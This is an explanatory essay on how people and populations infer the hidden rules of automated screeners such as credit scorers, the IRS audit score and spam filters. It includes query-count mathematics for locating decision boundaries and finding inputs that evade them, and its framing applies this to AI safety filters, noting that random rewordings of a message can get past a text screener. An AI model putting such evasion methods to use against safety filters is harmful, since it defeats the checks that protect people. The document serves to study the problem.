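# How populations learn the hidden rules of automated screeners, and what this means for AI safety filters

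## Hidden screeners and what it means for a population to learn one

An automated screener is a system that scores a case, usually a person or a piece of content, and accepts, rejects or flags it. Tax authorities use screeners to choose returns for audit, lenders to decide on loans, online platforms to hold back posts, and employers to narrow down job applications. AI companies use them as safety filters, which block dangerous requests to a model and dangerous answers from it. Operators usually keep the rule secret, often because they fear that people who knew it would exploit it, a reason *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes in discussing credit scoring. But people find out what a screener decided about them, and each decision carries a little information about the rule. Ten thousand borrowers who talk to each other may therefore learn a good deal about a lender's rule, even though one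 refused borrower learns almost nothing.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender combines her form with her credit file to get a list of features. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) used six from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper: the loan amount, available credit, use of bank cards, number of credit inquiries, length of credit history, and the share of accounts without late payments. A formula turns the features into a score. If her score is 58 out of 100 and the lender's threshold is 60, the lender refuses her the loan.

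The decision boundary is the line between the possible applications the screener accepts and those it rejects. Her application fell just on the wrong side of it. It was also a trial, a single submission whose outcome the submitter sees. Feedback is whatever she can observe of the decision, such as the refusal, a stated reason or even a delay. If she compares outcomes with friends who applied, they are pooling. In Germany, a data-donation platform did this on a large scale when its OpenSCHUFA project gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score. The explanation the friends settle on ("they turn down anyone with two cards") is a folk theory, an informal shared belief about how the screener decides. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) describes folk theories as growing out of practice and experience rather than technical knowledge. They may be true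 or false.

Screeners make two kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default. If the screener turns away 70 of those 100 and lets 30 through, its false negative rate, the share of cases it should catch but lets through, is 30 percent. If it also turns away 90 of the 900 who would have repaid, its false positive rate, the share of acceptable cases it wrongly catches, is 10 percent. (Much of the writing on credit counts an approval as the positive result, which swaps the two names.)

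### Improvement, presentation and misrepresentation

The lender wants to know who will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call this hidden quality the key characteristic, and everything the screener measures is a proxy for it. Gaming changes the proxy without changing the key characteristic. Their example is a health score that draws on a fitness tracker. Strapping the tracker to a dog is gaming because it raises the score without making the person healthier, while taking up exercise is not gaming because it does both.

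A borrower who learns that debt counts against her may pay some of it down. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, discuss a similar case, in which a would-be borrower starts paying on time and keeps her borrowing low relative to her salary. They say she is not gaming, because although her motive is strategic, she has probably become a better risk. Bambauer and Zarsky say that home buyers who do something similar, by starting to use credit cards and dutifully paying them off, are gaming, because this does not make anyone a more responsible debtor. The disagreement is more about cause and effect than about morals. Paying down debt leaves more income free for the next loan, whereas opening a card for show may not make the borrower a better risk.

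Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made this precise. Write Y for the true quality and f for the screener's rule. The improvement that f brings about is the average of Y after people have adapted to f, minus the average of Y before:

I(f) = E[Y after adapting to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company whose screener counts an applicant's contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, those applicants spend time gaining points without getting better at the job. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as working out which features cause the quality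 being screened for and which only accompany it.

An applicant who rewords her résumé to match the job advertisement changes her score but not her skills, so she is gaming by the formal definition, although she has not lied. *Strategic Classification* reserves the word "gaming" for such methods, which give an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". The new wording prevents a wrong decision if she can do the job and the screener would have rejected her over vocabulary, but it causes one if she cannot do the job. Legitimate presentation therefore deserves its own category, between improvement and misrepresentation.

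Misrepresentation is the easiest to recognise. Some benefits, such as the earned income tax credit in the United States, rise with earnings over part of the income range, so a claimant can gain by inventing income. Bambauer and Zarsky call this altered input. Cofone and Strandburg think it matters less than people suppose, because operators expect it and can check claims against employers' or banks' records. They also point out that asking for a fact on a form reveals that the fact probably counts.

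The three can look identical to the screener. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models people who can both improve and game. The classifier receives only the feature values they report, but their true qualification depends on how they reached those values. A rise in scores across a population therefore shows that people have responded to something, but not whether loans are now safer or riskier.

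### What there is to know, and who knows it

When a rule is one cutoff on one number, a borrower who learns the cutoff has learned the whole rule. When the rule uses six features, the boundary is a surface in six dimensions, but hardly any borrower needs to know its shape. She only needs to find one application that would pass and is close enough to her real circumstances that she can make the changes it requires.

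Someone who knows the whole boundary can work out the easiest way across it from any starting point, and can find another way if the operator closes the first. Someone who knows only one passing input can't do this, and the input helps other people only if they can reproduce it. A phrase in a résumé is easy to copy, but a friend's fifteen-year credit history is not. Even someone who knows the whole boundary may be unable to use that knowledge. Cofone and Strandburg describe a candidate of five foot one who discovers that the screener for a shelf-stacking job favours tall people.

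An individual learns by drawing conclusions from her own trials, but a population can learn in ways that none of its members does. Ten people who have each been refused once know little separately, yet their pooled cases may show what the refusals have in common. And if people simply copy whoever succeeded, practices that work can spread without anyone understanding why they work.

Pooling information can also mislead people. Ghalme and colleagues simulated borrowers on Prosper's real social network, assuming that each could see the features and outcomes of contacts up to two steps away and would use them to form their own guess at the lender's rule. One simulated borrower would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so her guess was badly off. She changed her features to fit it, and the screener rejected her.

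### Signs that a population has learned

Operators rarely see people exchanging tips, but they and outside researchers can see data. Three patterns in the data suggest learning, though each has other possible causes.

Bunching is an unusual pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. It is well documented in Colombia, where from 1994 municipalities interviewed households in poorer districts and a computer program turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997 the scoring algorithm reached municipal officials, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. In municipalities where suspiciously many families had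 given almost identical answers in the same month, 97 percent of those families scored below the cutoff. To rule out a real change in poverty, Camacho and Conover computed the same score from national household surveys, where nobody stood to gain from altering an answer, and found no break. Bunching alone shows that somebody knows the threshold without identifying who, but the break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which points to politicians as well as claimants.

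Round numbers can produce a spike too, because people often cluster at them for reasons unrelated to any policy (*Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, 2024), and thresholds are often round. A moving threshold separates the two explanations, since round numbers stay put. In Colombian public procurement, the value limits for simplified purchasing change every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases just under the small-purchase limit than a smooth distribution would have there. The spike moved with the limit each year, and they found no spike at the previous year's limit. These limits are public, so the study demonstrates a method for detecting responses to a threshold but doesn't show people discovering a hidden one.

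Retrying is a less obvious cause of bunching at a cutoff. The country of Georgia pays cash benefits according to a household score. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) found that first scores ran smoothly through the important cutoff of 65,000, while final scores bunched on the side that pays more. The rate of reassessments requested by households jumped by 20 percentage points at the cutoff, from a base of 10 percent, but the rate of reassessments started by the agency did not jump. The paper interprets this as manipulation by households. But if families who miss out ask again and families who qualify stop asking, random variation in scoring will move some of them across the cutoff, where they will stay, even if no family knows where the cutoff is.

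The absence of a spike is also hard to interpret. People with only a rough idea of a threshold spread out below it, which is why *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) drops the usual assumption that bunching is sharp. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested a rule that was actually confidential, the amounts above which the Danish bank Spar Nord raises money-laundering alerts. It looked for an excess of transactions just below each amount and a shortage above it, and found no evidence that launderers were evading the alerts or that the amounts had leaked. In simulations, the method always detected launderers when they split up 0.5 percent of transactions. At 0.1 percent, it missed them entirely in the smaller of two data sets, so a few well-informed launderers could have escaped notice.

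The second pattern is a practice that spreads along social ties. One taxpayer claims an odd deduction, and the next year her friends claim it. She may have influenced them, or they may have acted alike because friends tend to be similar to begin with. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the parent's question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. You might jump because your friend inspired you, because a shared taste for jumping made you friends, or because you are both on a bridge that is collapsing. They prove that when an unobserved trait shapes both friendship and behaviour, observational data alone cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges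 to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students who move to a neighbourhood where fast food replaces the grocery store. One gains weight quickly and the other months later, which looks like contagion. Similarly, the taxpayer and her friends might share an accountant. Even a practice that does pass from friend to friend may be worthless, since false folk theories spread the same way, so its spread is evidence of learning about the screener only if the practice also changes outcomes.

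The third is a falling detection rate for a screener that nobody has changed. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate, or 70 percent for the lender above. It can fall because people have learned to get through, or because of drift, a change over time in the inputs a screener receives. Jensen and colleagues found drift by accident when they compared transactions from before Spar Nord retired one of its alert thresholds with those from the same period a year later. Over one or two months they found no significant difference. Longer windows included part of Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, and the distributions differed, which they attributed to the lockdown and not to launderers. They measured transactions, not missed cases, but such a shift can make a screener less accurate even if nobody is trying to evade it.

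Deterrence can also lower the detection rate. If the clumsiest cheats give up, those who remain are harder to catch, so the rate falls even though there is less cheating. The measured rate can also change with the auditing. Missed cases stay unknown until somebody checks, so a more thorough audit will make last year's screener look worse than it did before.

### Four populations

Tax filers, benefit claimants, borrowers, content creators and job applicants all face hidden screeners, but under very different conditions. The table shows the usual pattern, which varies by country, lender and platform.

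| Population | Stakes | Trials per person | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax filers and benefit claimants | A refund or months of income; penalties for false statements | Few, often one a year | Weeks for a payment; an audit may come years later |
| Borrowers | A loan and its interest rate | A handful, each of which may affect the next | Minutes to days, sometimes with reasons |
| Content creators | Little for one post, possibly a livelihood for the account | Many, sometimes several a day | Hours to days, but low reach has many causes |
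| Job applicants | A job | Dozens or more in one search | Days to weeks, often silence |

A creator can experiment alone, but a filer mostly cannot and has to rely on other people's experience or pay for it. In Georgia, for example, a household that disputes its score must wait a year before it can ask for another interview. For borrowers, the number of credit inquiries was one of the six Prosper features, so an application can alter the score that the applicant is trying to understand. Job applicants get many trials but spread them over many employers, so someone with forty rejections may not know whether they came from forty different screeners or the same one.

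## How many trials it takes to find a boundary

The number of trials a population needs to find a boundary depends on the rule, on how people choose what to submit, and on whether they share the outcomes. When the rule is a single threshold, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the number. Rules with many features need harder mathematics, and the theorems about them hold only under conditions that real screeners often don't meet.

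### A single threshold

Suppose a screener judges each case by one number between 0 and 1 and accepts those at or above a secret threshold t. Someone who can submit any number and see the outcome at once can narrow down t by bisection, starting at 0.5. If the screener rejects 0.5, t is higher, and she tries 0.75. If it accepts 0.5, t is 0.5 or lower, and she tries 0.25. Each answer halves the range that could contain t, so ten answers leave a width of 1/1024. No other method guarantees a narrower range, because in the worst case a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of the possibilities.

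Most people can't search like this. A borrower has the income she has, applies once and moves on. So suppose instead that N people each submit one number, that chance spreads these numbers evenly over the scale, and that everyone pools the outcomes. The threshold must lie between the highest number the screener rejected and the lowest it accepted. The chance that no trial lands within a distance x above t is (1 − x)^N. Summing this over all distances from 0 to 1 − t gives the average size of the part of the gap above t, which is (1 − t^(N+1))/(N+1). The part below t has the same form with 1 − t in place of t, and together they make

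expected gap = (2 − t^(N+1) − (1 − t)^(N+1)) / (N + 1).

If 99 people pool one random trial each and the threshold is 0.5, the average gap is about 0.02. Without pooling, each person knows only one answer, and the formula with N = 1 gives an average gap of 0.75. Pooling therefore helps a great deal, but random trials are an inefficient way to search. One person using bisection gets the gap below 0.02 in six trials, and matching ten bisection trials would take about 2,047 random ones. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* states that, in general, finding a threshold that misjudges at most a share ε of cases takes about 1/ε random trials but only about log(1/ε) trials with bisection.

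A group that coordinates can do better than chance. If 1,023 people each submit one of 1,023 evenly spaced numbers, they narrow the threshold to 1/1024 of the range in a single round. This takes about a hundred times as many trials as one person bisecting the range, but the group doesn't have to wait for one answer before choosing the next trial. If answers come once a year, the group needs one year instead of the ten that bisecting takes. Few real groups are this organised, and few individuals can bisect, although loan officers who can score the same application repeatedly come close.

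### When some answers are wrong

Outcomes don't always follow the rule. A human reviewer may overturn a decision, or a friend may misremember what she put on the form. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A single wrong answer can lead plain bisection to the wrong threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the screener wrongly accepts the first trial at 0.5, the searcher will then look only below 0.5. The screener correctly rejects everything she tries there, so she becomes confident that the threshold is just under 0.5. With p = 0.1, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35 percent.

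The simplest remedy is to repeat each trial and go with the majority. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding guarantees that the majority is wrong with probability at most δ after

ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − p)²)

repeats. For δ = 0.05, that is about 10 repeats at p = 0.1 and 38 at p = 0.3. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 3 and 17 repeats are enough. But it has the right shape, since the cost climbs steeply as p approaches one half, where an answer carries no information at all. A ten-step search also needs all ten majorities to be right. Allowing each step a tenth of the total risk raises the guaranteed figures to 17 and 67 repeats per step, or 170 and 670 trials in place of the original ten.

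A more economical searcher doesn't settle each question before moving on. She keeps a running probability for every place where t might be, tries the point that splits the probability in half, and updates after each answer. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved that a search built on such updates needs about

log₂(n) / (1 − H(p))

trials, plus smaller terms that grow with the certainty she wants. Here n is the number of places where the threshold could be, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how much of each answer is lost to noise. For 1,024 places the main term is 19 trials at p = 0.1 and 84 at p = 0.3, although with so few places the smaller terms still matter. The theorem requires independent errors and the same p everywhere on the scale.

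In practice p is rarely the same everywhere. Reviewers tend to agree about clear cases and differ about borderline ones, so their answers are least reliable where the searcher needs them most. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyse this problem and compare it to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Each point on the scale has its own unknown chance of acceptance, which rises along the scale, and the searcher wants to find where it crosses a target such as one half. The number of trials is of order log(n)/ε², where ε is how close to the target the searcher wants to get, so halving ε quadruples the number of trials. For a billion points, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many trials as their method. They also warn that such formulas can mislead, because two earlier methods beat simple repetition in theory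 but have such large constants that even the better one would overtake it only when n exceeded about 10 to the power of 100 billion.

Errors may not be independent either. If a lender refuses a borrower because of a fraud flag she can't see, it will refuse her all 38 times, and the majority vote will only make her more confident in a wrong threshold. Pooling helps because other people's files don't carry the same flag. But with 99 reports and p = 0.1, about ten reports are still wrong, and the highest rejected number may well lie above the lowest accepted one. The members then have to look for the threshold that contradicts the fewest reports, so someone has to collect all the reports.

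### Rules with many features

A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With two features, its boundary is a straight line, and with six it is a flat surface in six dimensions.

A small group can easily fool itself about such a rule. If three borrowers are plotted on two features and don't fall in a line, some straight line will separate the accepted from the refused, whatever their outcomes were. With four borrowers this can fail. No line works if the accepted pair sit at opposite corners of a square and the refused pair at the other two. The VC dimension of a family of rules, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases the family can sort in every possible way. Linear rules in d features have a VC dimension of d + 1 (*The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). So for almost any seven borrowers, some linear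 rule in six features fits their outcomes perfectly, whatever those outcomes were. Their folk theory may therefore fit every case they know of and still be no use for predicting new ones.

How many cases are enough? Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, settled a question that had been open since 1974 by proving that a standard method, the support vector machine, can learn a linear rule from a number of examples of order

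d/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

and no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Here ε is the share of future cases that the learned rule may get wrong, and δ is the chance that the learning fails. For six features and both values at 0.05, the expression comes to about 180. With a hundred features it comes to about 2,060. These are orders of magnitude, since the true count includes a constant that the expression leaves out.

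The theorem holds if the screener's rule is linear, every reported outcome follows it, and the examples are drawn independently from the population to which people will apply the result. Borrowers who share outcomes with friends violate the last condition, because friends resemble each other. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, if no linear rule fits the outcomes exactly, the requirement rises to order d/ε², or about 2,400 examples for the same six features.

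Even a small ε can be misleading, because it measures mistakes on ordinary cases. People who act on a guess move to just beyond the boundary they think they have found, where small errors in the guess matter most. Ghalme and colleagues show that a guess can disagree with the lender's rule about very few applicants and still give the wrong result to many of those who change their applications in response to it.

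Choosing which inputs to try can greatly reduce the number of trials, as it does for a single threshold. In *Point Location and Active Learning*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner who can submit any combination of feature values and always gets a correct answer needs roughly d·log(1/ε) trials, apart from factors that grow slowly with d. For d = 6 features and ε = 0.001, that is about 60 trials, compared with 6,000 for random examples, ignoring constants.

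Hopkins and colleagues' theorem depends heavily on the learner being free to submit any case, even a combination of traits that no real person has. Dasgupta's learner may submit only cases that occur in the population, and borrowers and benefit claimants are mostly in the same position. In one of Dasgupta's examples, all real cases lie on a circle, and the rule accepts everything except one small slice that holds 1 percent of them. The slice could be in any of a hundred places, and each acceptance rules out only one, so the learner needs about fifty trials for an even chance of finding it, however cleverly she chooses. She cannot start bisecting until she has seen a rejection.

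Outsiders can learn nonlinear rules too. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if an operator can efficiently learn rules of some family from data, then outsiders who see enough of the resulting decisions can efficiently learn the operator's rule to any accuracy. If the screener switches at random between rules, some error remains. The outsiders' task is easier than the operator's because they are copying a rule they know belongs to the family, while the operator has to approximate real-world patterns that may not fit any rule in it. But outsiders need to see the full inputs behind the decisions, which people outside a lender or an employer seldom can.

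### One accepted input is cheaper than the whole boundary

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, developed a theory for people who need to find only one input that passes, not the whole boundary. It starts from the input a person would most like to submit, which the screener rejects. In the paper's running example, the person is a spammer and her ideal input is the message with the best sales pitch. Each change to that input makes it less useful to her, and the theory measures the total loss as a weighted sum of the changes. She tries to find an accepted input with the smallest possible loss, or close to it.

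Lowd and Meek assume that the rule is fixed and linear and that the answers are correct. They also assume that the person testing it knows what the features are, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one accepted and one rejected example. For features that vary continuously, they prove that she can estimate every weight as precisely as she likes. The number of trials is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem rather than exponentially. The proof uses bisection. Somewhere between the rejected example and the accepted one, changing a single feature flips the decision, which shows that this feature counts. Starting near the boundary, she then finds each other feature's relative weight by measuring how far it has to move to flip the decision. A feature that flips it after one unit weighs twice as much as one that needs two. Once she knows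 the weights, the easiest way to cross the boundary is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

Lowd and Meek prove that when features are either present or absent, such as words in a message, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. But if all changes count equally, an attacker can still find, in a polynomial number of trials, an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search only reduces the number of changes in an input that already passes, so she never has to work out what most of the features do.

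"Polynomial" can still mean a lot of trials. Lowd and Meek ran their method against two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled messages. When the simulated spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median run took 261,000 trials against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the runs ended within 17 percent of the smallest change that would get a message through. But 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other could not start, because none of the permitted changes flipped a decision. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and say that someone with knowledge of the field could use far fewer trials. Even 25,000 trials is too many for one person to make by hand. A crowd could make them, but each trial depends on the last, so somebody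 would have to direct the crowd rather than just pool whatever its members had happened to submit.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to curved boundaries. The only requirement on the boundary's shape is that one side, accepted or rejected, be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on that side stays within it. The other assumptions are close to Lowd and Meek's: the rule is fixed and has no randomness, and the searcher knows the features, can submit any point, and starts with one example from each side. The number of trials needed to learn the whole boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding one accepted input close to the one the searcher wants often takes far fewer.

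The reason is geometric. Suppose the rejected side is convex and cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The inputs within a given cost of the ideal one then form a diamond. Each corner reaches that cost by changing only one feature, up or down, so six features make twelve corners. If the screener rejects all twelve, convexity implies that it rejects everything inside the diamond, so any accepted input must have a higher cost. If it accepts a corner, she has found an accepted input at that cost. At most twelve trials therefore show whether the minimum cost is above or below the chosen amount, and she can bisect on cost, using a log scale. If she starts with an accepted input whose cost is 16 times an amount she knows is too low, she can get within 10 percent of the minimum in five rounds, or at most 60 trials. She will then know one good input but will have left most of the boundary unexplored.

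These savings depend on which side of the boundary is convex and how distance from the ideal input is measured. If the accepted side is convex, the method Nelson and colleagues use needs on the order of d⁵ trials for d features, or ten billion for a hundred features. If the rejected side is convex, the savings can disappear even when the screener's rule stays the same, because the measure has changed to straight-line distance. With that measure and a hundred features, no method can guarantee finding an input within 10 percent of the minimum distance in fewer than about 10³⁷ trials.

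Finding a method that works for many inputs is also harder than finding a single input that works. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) defines success as finding a way of slightly altering inputs that causes at least half as many errors as someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The lower bound on the number of trials this takes rises with the entropy of the boundary, which is roughly how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who hasn't seen the training data or the random choices made in training. An unpredictable boundary makes it harder for a borrower's friends to generalise from her successful application to their own.

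### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All of these counts assume that a person can make trials freely and see each result. Bisection loses most of its advantage when results come late, because it uses each result to choose the next trial. When some results stay hidden, the effect depends on which ones are missing. If a random half of the 99 people in the pooling example forget to report, the gap roughly doubles to 0.04. If only those who succeeded report, the group still learns of an accepted number, 0.51, that is about 0.01 above the threshold. But unless its members know that others tried lower numbers and failed, they can't tell whether 0.51 is close to the limit or far above it. This uncertainty matters mostly to people who can't reach 0.51.

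Trials may also carry penalties, usually heavier for rejections than for acceptances. Someone using bisection to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 needs at most seven trials, but all seven may end in rejection. If she can risk only two rejections, she may need 14 trials. If she can risk only one, she has to work down from the top in steps of 0.01 and may need 99. Penalizing rejections can therefore multiply the number of trials needed without changing the rule, and banning an account after a rejection works partly in this way. A population can spread the rejections among its members, but each member then has a reason to wait for someone else to go first, since only the person making the trial risks the penalty and everybody shares the result.

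Old results become misleading when the boundary moves. Suppose the threshold shifts by 0.0001 between consecutive pooled reports. The latest m random reports would leave a gap of about 2/m if the threshold stood still, but it may have moved by 0.0001 × m since the oldest of them. The sum of these two errors is smallest, at roughly 0.028, with about 141 reports, and including older reports makes the guess worse. A larger population gains only if it reports faster. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter whose operator retrains it often, and Nelson and colleagues asked the same about a filter that adapts while people are testing it.

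Trial counts are hardest to estimate for natural language. Testers can't bisect between a sentence that a screener accepts and one that it rejects, because there is no halfway point between two sentences. The screener converts text into numbers, but the people writing the text don't know those numbers. Even if they did, they would have to find a real sentence that produced the values they wanted, which Nelson and colleagues describe as generally difficult. Exhaustive search is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example of a rule that accepts exactly two inputs. Knowing one gives no hint about the other, so finding it takes either luck or an exponentially long search.

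But getting a message past a screener can take fewer trials than that, because people can express the same meaning in many ways. If a share s of the possible rewordings of a message would pass, someone who tries them at random needs 1/s trials on average, however many features the screener uses and however complex its boundary is. If s is one in a thousand and a thousand people each try one random rewording independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. Anyone who can copy the successful wording then needs no trials of their own.

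## Word of mouth among tax filers and benefit claimants

Most tax filers submit only about one return a year, so they can only copy what seems to have worked for someone else. Copying helps only if someone has learned something true about the rules. Filers and officials who had access to tax and benefit rules have exploited them on a large scale. There is much less evidence that ordinary filers have worked out an undisclosed rule.

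### The secret audit score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, to rank tax returns and help decide which ones to audit. An old IRS reference text, *Section 12. Examination/EP-EO/Appeals*, describes the formula as a weighted sum, calculated by computer, of certain basic characteristics of a return. The higher the score, the more likely it is that an audit would significantly change the tax owed, and examiners can ask for the returns with the highest scores. The weights come from research audits of a representative sample of returns. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, the IRS still uses DIF. The published version of the report blacks out part of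 the description.

A weighted sum is a linear rule, so outsiders could learn it from a manageable number of examples if they saw both the returns and the scores. Susan Long and her husband, who wanted to know how the IRS decides whom to audit, spent fourteen years in court trying to get such data. In 1979 they won an order for computer tapes from the research audits. Congress reversed their victories two years later, as the Department of Justice's *Congress Approves FOIA-Tax Action* (1981) reported. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

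In *Susan B. Long, et al., Plaintiffs-appellants, v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989), the Ninth Circuit applied the new clause to the Longs' own case and let the IRS withhold tapes it had used to develop the DIF formulas. The trial court had found that even partial disclosure "could easily allow educated insight" into the formulas. This was a reasonable worry, because someone with the tapes could fit a similar formula to the same data instead of inferring the rule from audits.

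The clause also covers the score on an individual return. In a 2019 email that Tax Notes published as *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an IRS lawyer advised that the agency would withhold a DIF score even if someone requested it in litigation. Newer systems are often also secret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of these were either too sensitive to report publicly or research projects exempt from public reporting.

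Filers can still see whether the IRS audits them, but they learn very little from this about how their returns were screened. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* described many selection methods and several phases of review in the division that covers small businesses and the self-employed. Most returns there were never selected. Returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, can take another route, in which a program called the Dependent Database flags them and a second model then gives them a risk score, FedScoop reported. An audited filer therefore doesn't know which screener selected her, and a filer who hears nothing may have had a low score or a high one that nobody acted on.

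Suppose, as a made-up example, that the IRS audits 4 in 1,000 filers and a certain deduction doubles the risk. Among 100 people who claim the deduction, the expected number of audits rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which nobody would notice. Even a group that already knew the ordinary rate would need outcomes from about 2,500 people who claimed the deduction to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. A large tax-preparation firm could collect that many outcomes, but a circle of friends couldn't.

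Many people nevertheless claim to know how the score works. Get IRS Help's *DIF Score Audit Selection*, a page from a tax-help firm, calls the filter "surprisingly predictable" and says the score measures how far a return departs from statistical norms. GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT How the IRS Decides* repeats much the same theory from a chatbot. The theory may be partly right, but the IRS says the formula is meant to predict whether an audit will change the tax, so an unusual return could score low if audits of similar returns rarely find anything. Neither article offers a test of the theory. A reader who keeps her deductions modest and escapes an audit may think the advice worked, although she would almost certainly have escaped one anyway.

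The evidence that filers have learned the scoring formula is therefore thin. There is also no good evidence that they haven't, since a researcher would need the scores to compare them with what people believe. Audit results can't settle the question, because DIF could become less productive either if filers learned the formula or if its models went out of date. An earlier inspector general's review, quoted in Tax Notes, found some other selection methods more productive than DIF and recommended updating its models more often.

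The IRS also learns slowly about its own screeners. TIGTA reviewed a newer model that suggests which issues to examine on an individual return. For tax year 2021, the first audits opened in October 2022 and the model finished its last run in February 2023, before most of the audits had ended. The IRS had tested its newer models before using them but had no ongoing process to check them for drift, so it might not have noticed if filers had begun to adapt.

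### A public rule that few people knew

The Earned Income Tax Credit is easier to study because the government publishes its schedule. In 2010, a parent with one child received 34 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum credit of $3,050 at an income of about $8,970. With two or more children, the credit was 40 cents per dollar, up to $5,036 at an income of about $12,590. Above these incomes, the credit stays flat and then shrinks. A self-employed parent who is willing to invent or hide income gains most by reporting the lowest income that qualifies for the full credit, because reporting more adds payroll tax without increasing the credit.

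Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, looked for people who reported this figure, using tax records from 1996 to 2009 on 77.6 million people who were probably eligible for the credit at some point. For each of 899 areas, they calculated the share of claimants with children who both had self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of the best figure. In 2008 the share was 2.4 percent nationally, 6.5 percent in Chicago and 0.6 percent in Rapid City, South Dakota. It could also differ sharply within a state. In Texas, it was 6.6 percent in the Rio Grande Valley and 2.5 percent in Corpus Christi, 150 miles away.

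At first, bunching was common in only a few places, such as southern Texas, New York City and Miami. It then spread across much of the country, and by 2009 it was nearly three times as common as in 1996. People with only wages didn't bunch, since their employers report their pay to the IRS. Among the self-employed, most of the bunching came from false reports. When auditors corrected a sample of returns, more than half of the bunching in them disappeared.

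The schedule is public, so the study measures how knowledge of it spreads, not how people infer a secret rule. But people may still not know a published rule. Chetty and colleagues cite interviews with 42 low-income families, 90 percent of whom had heard of the credit. Only two families knew they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it.

Differences between cities could have other causes, such as local attitudes to cheating, so Chetty and colleagues followed 21.9 million people who moved between areas. Among people who started in places with middling levels of bunching, those who moved to the tenth of areas with the most bunching became 1.9 percentage points more likely to bunch in their first year there, about half the gap between their old and new neighbours. Their average refund rose by $150. At most $77 of that came from people reporting exactly the income that brings the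 largest refund, so others must have moved closer to it.

People who moved to areas with less bunching mostly kept what they had learned. Refunds rose by about $60 when people moved to an area with one percentage point more bunching, but changed by a statistically insignificant $6 when they moved to an area with one point less. If people behaved like those around them, or if local enforcement determined how much they cheated, moving to a low-bunching area should have lowered refunds about as much as moving to a high-bunching area raised them. Knowledge would explain the difference, since people who learn the rules in one area still know them after they leave.

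However, the movers' tax returns don't show what they understood. A newcomer to Chicago may have learned the best figure from a neighbour, or may have hired a preparer who filled it in without explaining it. People planning to start a business may also have preferred certain cities, although this wouldn't easily explain why the effect of moving was so lopsided.

Another test used the birth of a first child, which makes a family eligible for a much larger credit. In the areas with the least bunching, self-employed parents' reported incomes hardly changed after the birth. In the areas with the most bunching, their reported incomes clustered around the most profitable amount. Parents in low-bunching areas seem to have been unaware of the whole credit schedule, not just its most profitable point.

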